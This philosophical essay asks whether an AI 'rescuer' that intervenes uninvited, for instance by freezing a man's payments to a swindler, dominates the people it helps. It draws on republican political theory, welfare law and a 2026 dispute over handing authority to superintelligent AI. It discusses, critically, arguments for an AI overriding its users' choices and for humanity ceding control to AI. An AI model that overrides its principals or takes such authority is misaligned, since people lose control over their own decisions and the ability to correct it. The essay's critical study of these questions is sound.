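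To show why, Luck imagines that humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI, and decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attack, while one that could would stop it. Luck thinks the second AI is better, although it dominates people. He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while something can still interfere when it is right to do so. A good dominator would treat the loss of freedom as a reason against interfering, so it would leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly but stop one who burned the child with a cigarette.

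The aliens and the burned child are both victims of somebody else. Mill would let the police protect them too, so these examples don't help much with the man with the savings, who is risking only his own money. To justify freezing the man's payment, Luck needs a case in which being under someone's power is good for a person, and he finds one in childhood.

Gheaus (2020) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents cannot raise children well without dominating them to some extent. On her definition, which is close to Pettit's (1997), someone's power over another person is dominating if nothing forces them to track that person's interests. Parents decide, mostly in private, what a child eats, where she lives and whom she sees. A state could remove this power only by monitoring families so closely that parents and children could not have the intimacy children need. Parents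 also have to make many quick decisions while running their own lives, and they cannot put the child first in every one.

She accepts this power more reluctantly than Luck's use of her conclusion suggests. She holds that children benefit from being raised by people who have this power, but not from its use, and she calls the domination regrettable even where other interests outweigh it. She would reduce it as far as possible, removing parents' power to refuse vaccinations that benefit the child and, above all, their power to keep other caring adults out of the child's life. She proposes universal early day care and a secular kind of godparent, so that children whose parents failed them could turn to someone else.

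Gheaus's reasons for leaving parents some unchecked power apply poorly to an AI. Parents need discretion because they share a home with the child and have lives of their own. An AI has no private or family life for an inspector to disrupt, though an inspector who reviewed its decisions might learn more about the recipients than they would like. Gheaus also thinks adults may reasonably put up with some domination from people they love, partly because, unlike children, they can leave, but they could not leave a rescuer that was everywhere.

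Luck grants that it may be permissible to dominate children in ways that would be wrong for adults. He mentions that someone could compare humans and a superintelligent AI to children and their parents, but he does not make that argument himself. He uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, which is a modest claim and probably true.

Luck also says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. Swinburne's God is good by definition, whereas an AI is good only if its makers succeeded. People would have to judge this from outside, and a very capable AI might pass their tests without being good. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply to Luck in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that his approach is highly problematic if people understand how such an AI works, and even more so if they do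 not. Unlike God, an AI could also have owners able to retrain it, so a person who would welcome God's power might not welcome the AI's. Luck therefore gives people a reason to be glad if a good dominator existed, but a much weaker reason to build one whose goodness they cannot check.

### Power that is almost never used

Luck accepts that a friendly AI would take away some freedom and thinks the loss could be worth it. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would say that hardly any freedom was lost. Simpson reports their view that freedom as non-interference can explain everything valuable in the republican idea, as long as it accounts for how probable interference is over time. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours but they are no less free, because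 he is not going to interfere with them.

On this view, ordinary masters still make their slaves less free. Most of them interfere, and a slave who has to flatter his master cannot both do what he wants and skip the flattery, so he has lost that combination of choices even on a day when the master does not interfere. But a power that its holder reliably does not use takes away little or no freedom.

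Suppose the man with the savings makes 500 payments a year for 20 years, or 10,000 in total. He might live under any of three AIs. The figures are invented, and both measures are simplified.

| What the AI can do | Payments it stops or delays | Freedom lost by probability of interference | Freedom lost by domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze any payment, but it is so restrained that it freezes 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 on average | 0.001 per cent of payments | All 10,000 payments are under its power |
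| Freeze any payment, and it freezes whatever looks unwise | 200 | 2 per cent of payments | All 10,000 payments are under its power |
| Delay payments above a sum the man has set, until he cancels the instruction | 40 | 0.4 per cent of payments | None, because he controls the delays |

Carter and Kramer would rank the restrained AI first. Pettit would instead choose the AI that follows the man's instructions, even though it gets in his way 400 times as often as the restrained AI. Pettit would see little difference between the restrained AI and the meddling one, though he might give the restrained one some credit for its reluctance to intrude.

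Each side finds the other's ranking strange. Critics of Pettit think that a person whose payment is on hold is to that extent unfree, whoever wrote the rule. Simpson cites Pettit's statement that imprisonment need not take away freedom as the best evidence that Pettit's account has gone wrong. Republicans can reply by pointing to the slave who supposedly becomes freer by humouring his master. Simpson fears a stand-off over words. Even the order of words in a description of the AI can suggest a side, since "it won't interfere, but could" sounds republican and "it could interfere, but won't" sounds like Carter.

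A better reply is that probability matters, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 describes only the AI's present character. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that new owners retrain it to freeze a fifth of the man's payments from then on. Over 20 years, he would spend an average of about 0.21 years under the new policy. That period would cover 105 payments, and the AI would freeze 21 of them, about 200 times as many as its own lapses would. A change in policy would also affect every recipient on the same day.

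Someone who cared only about the probability of interference should thus worry less about the AI's character than about who can change it, and would want many of the outside checks that republicans want. The two sides would still disagree about a company that everyone could trust completely, because Pettit would insist on checking it and Carter and Kramer would have no reason to.

### A crowd can overpower anyone

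Simpson's more radical objection is that nobody can be free by Pettit's later definition. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of them strong enough to control him alone. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave is plainly at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. If all three are benevolent, two would have to change their minds, but the slave still does as he likes only because they let him.

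Simpson also describes a young Dalit man, from the group once called untouchable, drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. In the example, everyone in the village has since come to reject caste, so he pumps the water without thinking about it. Only his neighbours' moral convictions protect him, and Pettit does not accept a master's moral convictions as protection for a slave.

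The state cannot solve the problem, because Pettit relies on citizens to keep the state in check, by rebelling as a last resort. If citizens are too weak to bring down the government, it dominates them all. But if they are strong enough to do so, they can also overpower any individual citizen, and so they dominate one another.

A republican could answer that only a single agent can dominate, and a crowd is not one. Kolodny has worked out a test for this, though he does not endorse it. Under the test, a party has the power to interfere only if it could do so simply by deciding to, while everyone else's intentions stayed the same. No single villager could. Simpson objects that the test misses powers that people hold together. Holidaymakers on a beach might be able to form a chain and pull a swimmer out of the sea, although none of them could save him alone. By the test, nobody on the beach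 has the power to rescue him, but it still makes sense for him to call for help. Pettit's theory needs shared powers of this kind, because the power to revolt is one of them.

Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. In his view, people with enough inner restraint do not threaten anyone's freedom. If this is true of the villagers, a defender of the rescuer can ask why it should not be true of an AI with equally firm restraint. Simpson also looks for something that could protect people without depending on anyone's will. He rejects social disapproval because people have to back it up with penalties, but he remarks that machines may one day provide such protection. A machine that protected people as a sea wall does, with no will of its own and no owner who could redirect it, might free them from one another without putting them under anyone's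 power, though an AI that decides which payments are unwise is not much like a sea wall.

The power of crowds is also a poor reason to accept the power of an AI. People can choose not to build a rescuer that can freeze their accounts, whereas they have to live near others who might gang up on them. A mob also has to gather and agree on a victim, and its members can lose their nerve. The AI meets Kolodny's test alone, because its decision to freeze a payment would stop the payment even if nobody else changed their mind. Copies of one model would not need to persuade each other to act, as members of a mob do.

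It is also unclear whether republican freedom is impossible. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) thinks it might be possible, but finds its demand for protection too vague to be sure. Simpson himself calls it a triumph of governance when mob attacks become unlikely. That remark fits Carter and Kramer's view better than Pettit's, but it also gives people a reason to keep improving the outside checks rather than settle for good character.

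According to Simpson, Kolodny thinks the trouble with a kind master is subordination rather than lost freedom. Even if a slave knows that his master will never interfere, and so has no reason to flatter him, something is still badly wrong because the slave ranks below the master.

The rescuer's case is stronger if people cannot rank below an AI. Nobody is the social inferior of a lift that will not move while its doors are open. If one AI watched over judges and cleaners on the same terms, neither group would rank below the other because of it. The company that owned the AI would be harder to excuse, since its directors are people and would hold power over their fellow citizens. It could also create ranks among its customers by letting rich ones buy an exemption from being overruled.

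### People who are already unfree

The man with the savings is a convenient example for critics of rescue, because he is fairly free before the AI arrives. A woman whose husband keeps her wages, reads her messages and hits her if she goes out has much less freedom for an AI to take away. Republicans should take this point seriously, since they object to private power as much as to the state's.

An AI can weaken a dominator's power over people just by being available as another source of help. Gheaus quotes Pettit's remark that a person can dominate others by being the only doctor or police officer whose help they may need. She argues that a child with several independent sources of care gains the means to contest her parents' decisions. Adults would gain something similar too. A tenant who can't raise a deposit on another flat, for example, has to put up with her landlord's remarks about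 her visitors. If an AI could find her the deposit, she would be in a stronger position whether or not she moved.

To compare the domination a rescuer ends with the domination it creates, suppose a town has 1,000 adults who each make 100 important choices a month. Twenty of them have a partner who has unchecked power over 80 of those choices and interferes in 30. Nobody dominates the other 980. An AI could end the partners' power by opening accounts the partners cannot reach, calling the police and finding the victims somewhere to live. To do this, it needs unchecked power over 10 choices a month for each person it protects, and it interferes in one in 1,000 of those.

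| | Choices under unchecked power each month | Choices interfered with each month |
|---|---|---|
| No rescuer | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| A rescuer for all 1,000 adults | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 |
| A rescuer for the 20 victims only | 20 × 10 = 200 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 |

Anyone who counts interference would want everyone to have the rescuer, because that cuts the number of choices interfered with from 600 to 10. But it also brings 980 free people under the rescuer's power and raises the number of dominated choices more than sixfold, so anyone who simply adds up dominated choices would reject it. By that count, the rescuer would reduce domination only if more than one adult in eight had such a partner.

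But republicans can give some dominated choices more weight than others. A man who hits his wife can impose a far heavier penalty than an AI that delays a payment. If each choice under a violent partner counts for more than 6.25 choices under the AI, the rescuer for all reduces domination overall. People who care most about the worst off would also favour it, since the victims go from 80 dominated choices to 10.

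Protecting only the victims does best in both columns, but to identify them itself, an AI would first have to watch everyone. If it instead waited for victims to come forward and half did, the town would have 900 dominated choices and about 300 interferences. Both figures are lower than with no rescuer, but ten victims would be no better off, quite possibly those whose partners watch them most closely.

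The violent partners also lose the ability to control someone else, a loss few people would mourn. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* suggests that morally better machines might take away people's freedom to discriminate in favour of their own tribes, and adds that losing a freedom to behave badly is not always a bad thing. But the same reasoning could justify too much if the AI also decided what counted as behaving badly.

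Republicans have a good reply to the town example, which is that a rescue can end. Firefighters carry people out of a building and go back to the station. If a kind man buys a slave from a cruel one, the slave's life gets much better, but he still has a master. If the AI gives the woman an account and a front-door key that only she controls, it can then give up its power over her, leaving her with no dominated choices. So anyone who defends a permanent rescuer has to explain why its power must outlast the emergency.

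A woman who has left her husband may need someone to watch her door for years if he has found out her new address. She could sensibly accept the AI's protection on imperfect terms, and it would be cruel to withhold it until philosophical objections to those terms were resolved. Her need is a reason for the AI to have power over her door for as long as she is in danger, but not over her neighbours' bank accounts.

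### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, executives at the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported on a view she described as common inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning, as Mills summarised it, is close to the case for a rescuer. It holds that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any person can.

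Mills connected this view with remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in a February interview that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years earlier, which came out in litigation, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had argued for human control of AI in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

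Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball told Mills that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, and that some people there think it is good and others do not.

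Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) in Newsweek. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that even if a central authority made decisions faster and more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-government.

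Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He said that more autonomy for AI in such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and "will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). But he also thought society might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors, and to slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing their jobs.

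Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei and Altman, who called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, therefore took much the same public position on who should govern. Amodei's reason is close to Pettit's, since he would object even to an AI that governed well. But an always-present rescuer does not fit neatly on either side of his distinction between performing tasks and governing. Driving a passenger who asked for a lift is a task. Mills describes some supporters of self-driving cars who think that people should drive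 far less, if at all, once the cars are safer. A rule that kept people from driving would be a way of governing them. An AI that froze the man's payment would complete a task for his bank, but it would also make a decision about his life that he had not asked it to make.

Matthew Adelstein, a blogger outside the AI companies, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks it could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Before handing over, he would want strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming. They would also need coherent values that they could still revise, and a record of good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company.

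Adelstein expects the objection that this would disenfranchise people. He answers that representative democracy already hands decisions to somebody else, and that on several plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who has a say in them. He also proposes political rights for AIs, which could eventually outnumber humans. Granting those rights would weaken the defence of the rescuer based on Kolodny's view, because AIs with votes would be members of society, and humans could rank below them.

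But voters can remove their representatives. When Adelstein discussed his essay on a podcast with Forethought, the research organisation where he had been a visiting scholar, the question came up of whether people should be able to take control back from the AIs. Republicans would have much less to object to if people could. But one of Adelstein's reasons for a handover is that people would probably not believe an AI that told them an unwelcome moral truth, or would not act on it. People who were free to take control back could do so because they disbelieved the AI or were unwilling to act on what it told them.

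## Whether institutions protect recipients or only relocate the power over them

Ignatieff's pensioners were glad to depend on the state rather than on him. But the state can cut a pension, and its officials decide who qualifies for one. If public provision only transfers power over needy people to the state, they would be no safer with an AI rescuer run by a government than with one run by a company.

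### Kant on why support should be public

Kant warned private givers against forcing gifts on people but thought the state could force the rich to support the poor. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that the government may make the wealthy provide for people who cannot meet "even their most necessary natural needs" (6:325–326). He thinks the wealthy owe this because they too need the state's protection to live. He wanted the money to come from taxes and not merely from voluntary contributions. Faggion, in *Kantian Right and Poverty Relief*, considers that much beyond dispute but finds Kant's reasons far from clear.

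The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the most influential reconstruction of those reasons in *Authority and Coercion*. On his reading of Kant, people are free when they can decide what to do with their own bodies and belongings without anyone else's permission. Like Pettit, he counts a slave with a kind master as unfree. He thinks someone who can live only on another person's generosity is in much the same position, since the recipient can do nothing unless the giver agrees. Nobody could consent to a legal order that might leave them like this, because they would be agreeing to give up their freedom altogether. The state must therefore support people in extreme need unconditionally, and it may tax others to pay for this.

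The argument applies even if the giver is generous and wise. Ripstein holds that without shared institutions, people would impose on one another even when they acted in good faith, because general principles do not settle particular cases. Two honest neighbours can agree that anyone may take abandoned property and still disagree about whether a bicycle left in the rain for a year is abandoned. If the stronger neighbour takes the bicycle, he forces his reading of the principle on the other. An AI that decided who was in need would do the same, however good its reading was.

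Ripstein's remedy is a legislature to make the rules, courts to apply them and an executive to enforce them. An AI could carry out a legislature's rules. But if it also wrote the rules and settled disputes about them, it would be in the stronger neighbour's position, even if a ministry owned it.

Davies (2020), in *Kant on Welfare*, thinks Ripstein's argument fails. Ripstein compares the poor to landless people in a country where all land is private. They would do wrong merely by standing somewhere without the owner's permission. Davies replies that poor people already have permission to use their bodies and the little they own, but lack means. Kant held that the law can only require people to refrain from doing things, so a duty to supply means is hard to reconcile with his view.

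Defenders of Ripstein's reading point to the law of property. *Redistribution in the Kantian State* (Mikalsen, 2025) explains that the state enforces rules that let some people accumulate wealth while others end up with nothing, and that under those rules the poor can lawfully get what they need only through somebody's goodwill. A hungry woman outside a bakery could feed herself if the law did not forbid her to take the bread. This seems a fair answer to Davies when the help is food or shelter. It works less well when the help is a warning about a swindler, because the person who needs the warning lacks information, and property rights may not be what keeps it from him. So the Kantian argument supports public provision of basic necessities but applies less well to much of what an AI rescuer would do.

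Public provision would not entitle the state to manage the people it supported, either. Mikalsen argues that a doctor who treats patients without giving them the chance to consent draws them into a purpose they have not chosen, even if the treatment serves their interests as they see them. Mikalsen also contrasts Pettit, who wants the state to promote non-domination as a goal, with Kant, who limits the means anyone may use. A Kantian state could not put a town's 980 free adults under a rescuer's unchecked power to free 20 others, even if that reduced total domination.

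### The caseworker at the door

Barbara James lived in New York City with her small son, Maurice, on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a welfare programme for poor families. In May 1969 a caseworker wrote to James that she would visit her at home the following week. James telephoned to say she would supply any relevant information, but not in her home. She took a lawyer to a hearing and offered again to meet elsewhere. The city stopped her benefits, although she said she and Maurice had no other income.

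In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyman v. James* (1971), six of the nine justices sided with the city. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that the caseworker's visit was not a search in the constitutional sense, because nobody would force their way in. If James refused, the aid would stop, and the choice was "entirely hers". Even if the visit was a search, he thought it was reasonable, because the caseworker had given notice, the rules forbade snooping and visits outside working hours, and the public had an interest in checking that the money was reaching the child.

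Blackmun also compared the state to a private benefactor. He wrote that someone who gives to charity expects to know how the recipient uses the money, and that the public might well expect more because it holds its funds in trust. He hoped that the caseworker would be "a friend to one in need". In 1946, Smith had urged relief agencies to stop thinking of themselves as benefactors and to regard themselves as paying what they owed.

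The city had some reason to worry about the child, Maurice, because James's file mentioned that he had fractured his skull and that a rat had possibly bitten him. But Marshall, dissenting in *Wyman v. James*, argued that James had offered all the information the officials wanted and that they claimed no grounds for suspecting fraud or abuse. Twelve other recipients swore that caseworkers usually arrived without notice and sometimes asked very personal questions in front of children.

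Justice Douglas, who also dissented, asked whether the government could use its money to "buy up" people's constitutional rights. He pointed out that in 1969 the government paid nearly 129,000 farmers at least $5,000 each, partly for not growing crops. He doubted that the Court would have let inspectors into a rich cotton farmer's home on the same terms.

James's case shows that public funding and a right to a hearing may not be enough to make a recipient independent. The agency set the terms, and she had nowhere else to go. In a McGill University thesis, Yi Yang argues more generally that legislation does not effectively control how officials use their discretion.

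An AI could make the caseworker's visit unnecessary by checking electricity use, school registers and bank records. This would spare recipients the embarrassment of a caseworker arriving while they had guests, but the AI could go on checking long after a caseworker would have left. A New York rule that might have limited this let officials consult outside sources, other than public records, only with the recipient's permission. However, the same law let them withhold aid from anyone who refused until they were satisfied that the person was eligible.

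### A payment without an application

Some republicans would protect recipients by giving officials less to decide. Taylor observes that almost all state aid comes with conditions, such as looking for work or having a child vaccinated, so officials need the power to investigate recipients and cut some of them off. Appeals limit this power without removing it. Lovett admits that even a means test requires so much discretion that a welfare agency may simply replace one arbitrary giver with another. He and Pettit therefore favour an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone, rich or poor, working or not.

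*Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025), an article in the journal Basic Income Studies, sets out the republican case for a basic income. Recipients do not have to persuade an official that they are looking for work. People thinking of leaving a job also know that the payments will continue, whereas an official might reject their claim for unemployment benefit. And because each person usually gets a separate payment, a wife does not need her husband's share, or his permission, to leave him. *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2024) treats this independence as a status that a person either has or lacks, unlike the freedom that grows or shrinks as other people remove or add restrictions.

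The main practical objection to a basic income is its cost. Taylor calculates that if the United States had turned all its public social spending except health care into a basic income in 2013, each person would have received about $5,600, when the poverty line for a single adult was about $12,000. He also cites the economist James Tobin's rule that a basic income worth a given percentage of average income raises the average tax rate by the same number of percentage points. If taxes already take 20 per cent of income, a basic income worth 60 per cent of the average would push the rate to 80 per cent, although people would get much of that back as their own payment.

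A basic income also leaves voters with power over recipients. Swiss voters rejected one in 2016, with 77 per cent against. Taylor warns that voters who had adopted one might later add conditions if they disliked seeing people live on it without working. Some republicans would write the payment into the constitution, which would make it harder to take away but also harder to introduce.

A basic income protects people partly because the payer needs to know very little about them. An AI that rescues people needs to know much more, because it has to notice that a particular man is drowning, or is about to send his savings to a swindler, and then judge what to do. Legislators could settle some cases in advance, for instance by letting an AI call an ambulance whenever a heart monitor detects no pulse, but most rescues would still require judgement. A basic income could make the AI's judgement matter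 less, though, because a woman with a secure income could turn down its advice, and everything else it offered, without going hungry.

### Pullman and the freedom to leave

Taylor would let givers keep their discretion but make it easy for recipients to leave one giver for another. In a competitive labour market, an employer who bullies his workers loses them to other employers. Taylor thinks charity can work the same way if there are many givers and recipients know about them all and can easily move between them. A single giver, or a group that coordinates, can set whatever terms it likes.

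His example of a single giver is Pullman, Illinois, the company town where workers had good housing and schooling but had to live by George Pullman's rules. The economist Richard Ely described the town in *Pullman*, written for Harper's magazine in 1885, when it had about 8,000 residents. Ely admired the architecture and neat lawns, and put rents at about three-fifths of Chicago's. But he found that the company owned all the buildings and land, so even a church could only rent. Taylor says the company allowed just one church and charged so much for it that it mostly stood empty. All but one of the school board's members were officers of the company or related firms. When a senior official wanted a census of the town, he told a junior one to take it.

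According to the Chicago Architecture Center's *5 things to know about Pullman*, the company could end a lease on a whim. Taylor thinks Pullman kept rival charities out because they might have weakened his hold over his workers.

Taylor treats the houses and schools as charity funded by the company's market power, but Ely reported that "nothing in Pullman is free" and that even the library charged three dollars a year. The National Park Service describes the housing as a "strict investment" that paid shareholders 6 per cent. Pullman also expected pleasant surroundings to keep workers from drinking, swearing or striking. But the workers went on strike in 1894, and many were soon destitute, according to the National Park Service's *The Pullman Story Part 2*.

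Pullman could control his tenants because he employed them, owned their homes and ran most of the town's services. More charities offering food would not have freed them from that control. A company would hold a similar position if its AI managed people's money, health care and home security, because customers who had a dispute with it over one service might lose all three.

Workers were free to live outside the town, and thirty bars stood just beyond its limits, in Kensington. But a historian told the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that, by an unwritten rule, the company might protect its tenants a little when it cut hours or jobs. A worker who moved out to escape the inspectors therefore risked his wages.

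People may also stay because they fear losing what they have. The 2025 article on basic income argues that people judge a change by how much worse off it would leave them, not by whether they could survive it. In 2022, unemployment insurance could replace 78 per cent of the income of a single Danish worker on two-thirds of the average wage, and no realistic basic income would pay as much. By the same reasoning, a woman whose AI has run her household smoothly for ten years may be afraid to give it up, even if she could manage well without it.

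Taylor does not expect competition to arise by itself, so he wants the state to stop charities from colluding, tell recipients where else they can go, and subsidise charities generously. Where a town still has too few givers, the state should pay for recipients to move or offer help itself, as one provider among many. He worries about the state doing more than this because public spending reduces private giving, by 50 to 73 cents per dollar spent according to studies he cites. Each dollar of state spending would then add only 27 to 50 cents to the total available to the poor, and more of that total would come from a single source.

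Miklós and Tanyi praise institutions for stopping helpers from getting in each other's way, whereas Taylor wants helpers to remain rivals. In *Donations Without Domination*, he gives the example of Catholics and Lutherans who combine their soup kitchens. The merger saves money, but someone who has quarrelled with the cook now has nowhere else to eat. An AI that planned all the charity in a city would presumably remove duplication much more thoroughly, leaving recipients with even fewer alternatives.

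Competition protects recipients less when help is scarce. If a hundred people want a shelter's forty beds, the shelter has no need to compete for residents. Taylor relies on generous subsidies to prevent this. He also concedes that some unpopular people, such as sex offenders, might find few willing helpers, and suggests non-discrimination rules and more public provision for them. He claims that either his model or a basic income would be better than a traditional welfare state, but not that his model is better than a basic income.

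People also cannot compare providers in the middle of an emergency. A drowning person has to accept whichever rescuer comes, so any choice of provider has to come earlier.

### Which features protect recipients

These disputes suggest five features of an institution that might protect the people it helps: they have a legal claim to help, so nobody has discretion to refuse it; help begins only when they apply; the helper knows little about them; they owe no particular person gratitude; and they can get help elsewhere. The features of an AI rescuer would depend on who ran it and whether it had rivals.

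| Feature | A lone AI rescuer | An AI run by a public agency | Several competing AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal claim to help | No. Even if it always helps, nobody can make it | Yes, if a statute grants one and courts enforce it, but conditions may come attached | Only under a contract, so people who cannot pay would need a subsidy |
| Help begins with an application | No. It looks for people in need | Only if the law requires it | Usually, because people have to sign up |
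| Limited knowledge of the recipient | No. It needs information to find them | Only if the law stops it from combining records | Partly. Each may know less, unless they share data |
| No personal debt of gratitude | Probably. It needs no thanks, though people may feel they owe it some | Yes | Mostly, since customers pay for the service |
| Alternatives | No | Few, if it has driven out other helpers | Yes, if the services really differ and leaving is cheap |

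A lone rescuer does worst, and how well the other two do depends largely on the law. The earlier cases suggest that some features matter more than others. Barbara James had applied for aid and owed no individual caseworker any thanks. Pullman's tenants paid rent and had little reason to be grateful. Yet neither James nor the tenants were independent, so not owing anyone gratitude seems to protect people's pride more than their freedom.

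Basic income shows that people can be fairly secure with only one source of help, because they have a firm claim to it and the payer has little reason to investigate them. In Taylor's model, recipients have no firm claim on any particular giver, but they can leave. An unconditional claim and real alternatives can therefore partly substitute for each other. James had no real alternative, and her claim lapsed when she refused the visit.

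Limiting what the helper knows supports both other protections, unconditional claims and a choice of services. If an agency can watch everyone at almost no cost, legislators will find it easier to add conditions to a previously unconditional claim. A choice of services is also less useful if they can all read the same file, because someone who quarrelled with one could not make a fresh start with another. But a helper that knows little will miss some people in trouble, which is a more serious drawback than the other protections have.

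A person who has to apply for help decides when a helper may enter her life, but she then has to answer its questions. A basic income removes both the application and most of the questions. A lone AI rescuer would remove the application and answer the questions itself, from whatever data it could find. People too ill or frightened to apply might be glad of that, but everyone else would lose the choice of when to be examined. A public agency could compromise by using its AI to tell people what help they had a right to and leaving them to claim it.

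### Rival services that run on one model

Competition between AI services could protect people from the companies that run them. If one company raised its prices, sold its customers' data or held their payments for a week, the customers could move to a company with better terms, even if both used the same AI model. In that case, though, they would often get the same judgement from the new service.

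Suppose each service wrongly turns down one deserving request for help in 50. If the services make their mistakes independently, two will both turn down about one deserving request in 2,500, and three will all turn down about one in 125,000. But if all three run on the same model and see the same information, they will tend to turn down the same requests. The share of deserving requests that every service turns down then stays close to one in 50, however many such services join the market.

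The real figure would probably fall between these extremes. Companies can give the same model different instructions, so one might hold any large payment to a new account while another only sends a warning. But services with different models might still make the same mistakes if they relied on the same blacklist of suspicious accounts.

Taylor treats a well-organised group of givers as equivalent to a single giver. Rival services that use the same model could leave recipients in much the same position without any agreement between the companies, so authorities looking for collusion, as Taylor wants, would find none. The model's developer might also hold power over every recipient at once, although recipients would probably have no contract with the developer and many would not know its name.

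Some of Taylor's remedies would still help. The state could publish which model each service used, as he wants it to publish where charities are and whom they accept. It could also offer a public service, if it ran on a different model from the private ones. If the state bought the most popular model because it was the cheapest, the public service would not give people a second opinion.

Competition could make things worse if the services acted without being asked. Suppose five of them watch the man with the savings, and each wrongly blocks 2 per cent of his payments. If their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly block about 9.6 per cent of his payments (1 − 0.98⁵). If they all run on the same model, the figure stays near 2 per cent. Different models therefore help him when he is looking for a service willing to assist him, but they lead to more interference when every service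 may step in uninvited. He would gain from their differences only if he could choose one service in advance and keep the other four out.

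## What unrequested and constant help does to the people who receive it

Mill compared judgement to a muscle that improves only with use, and Yudkowsky worried that people who counted on rescue would stop trying. These are testable claims about how people respond to help. Nobody has studied an always-present AI rescuer, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of office software, chatbots, hospital equipment and psychiatric wards. Some of the help in these studies is unrequested, such as a pop-up message offering to improve someone's presentation. Some is requested but constant, as when a programmer consults an AI all afternoon. Some is forced, as when the police take a patient to hospital.

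None of these researchers measured domination, and a person can be dominated without any measurable harm. A programmer who prefers to let an AI fix her bugs may lose a skill without losing any freedom. But losing a skill can affect her freedom indirectly, for instance if she can no longer manage without the helper.

### An offer to help with the slides

Earlier research on colleagues found that people often welcome help they have requested, but may take unrequested help as a sign that somebody thinks they are incapable. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether people react to AI in the same way. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking for help, and others imagined a helper who volunteered. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants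 then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and their ratings were used to measure how threatened they felt.

People felt least threatened by a colleague they had asked for help, with an average score of 1.83, and most threatened by a colleague who volunteered it, at 2.83. For ChatGPT, the averages were 2.37 for requested help and 2.70 for unrequested help. Being unrequested raised the score by about four-fifths of a standard deviation when the help came from a colleague, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation when it came from ChatGPT.

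Unrequested help from the AI was no more threatening than unrequested help from a person, but when people had asked for help, the AI's help was more threatening. Harari and Amir suggest this is because people who ask a colleague for a favour expect to return it one day, which nobody can do for an AI, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, a helper that needs nothing in return may hurt people's pride more than one that does.

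In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Its average threat score was 2.47 when it waited for a request, 2.93 when it offered to help and asked whether to proceed, and 2.84 when it sent a draft and said it had taken the liberty. The AI that asked permission was no less threatening than the one that went ahead, since the small difference between their scores could easily be chance.

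This result does not count against asking first, though it is awkward for people who want helpers to do so. A man may be as insulted when an AI asks whether to hold his payment as when it holds the payment without asking, but he can refuse only if it asks. Asking therefore protects his liberty even if the insult harms his welfare. The two may be connected in practice, because people who felt more threatened also said they were less willing to accept the help. Some people might send money to a swindler partly to show that they did not need the warning.

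The participants only imagined these situations and reported what they thought they would do. Preparing slides for a client is a visible test of competence, so people might mind less if an AI volunteered to watch for gas leaks. Harari and Amir acknowledge that the messages differed in tone as well as in who spoke first. Their results are reasonable evidence that unrequested AI help can be mildly hurtful, but they do not show how long the hurt lasts or whether people get used to it.

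A designer might hide the help to spare people's feelings. Neither experiment tested this, but someone who never learns of a rescue can hardly feel insulted by it. Kant advised rich benefactors to give in secret for much the same reason. But people cannot refuse help they don't know about, so a company that judged its AI only by how people felt afterwards would have a reason to prefer the version that gave them the least control.

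### Stricter rules for other people

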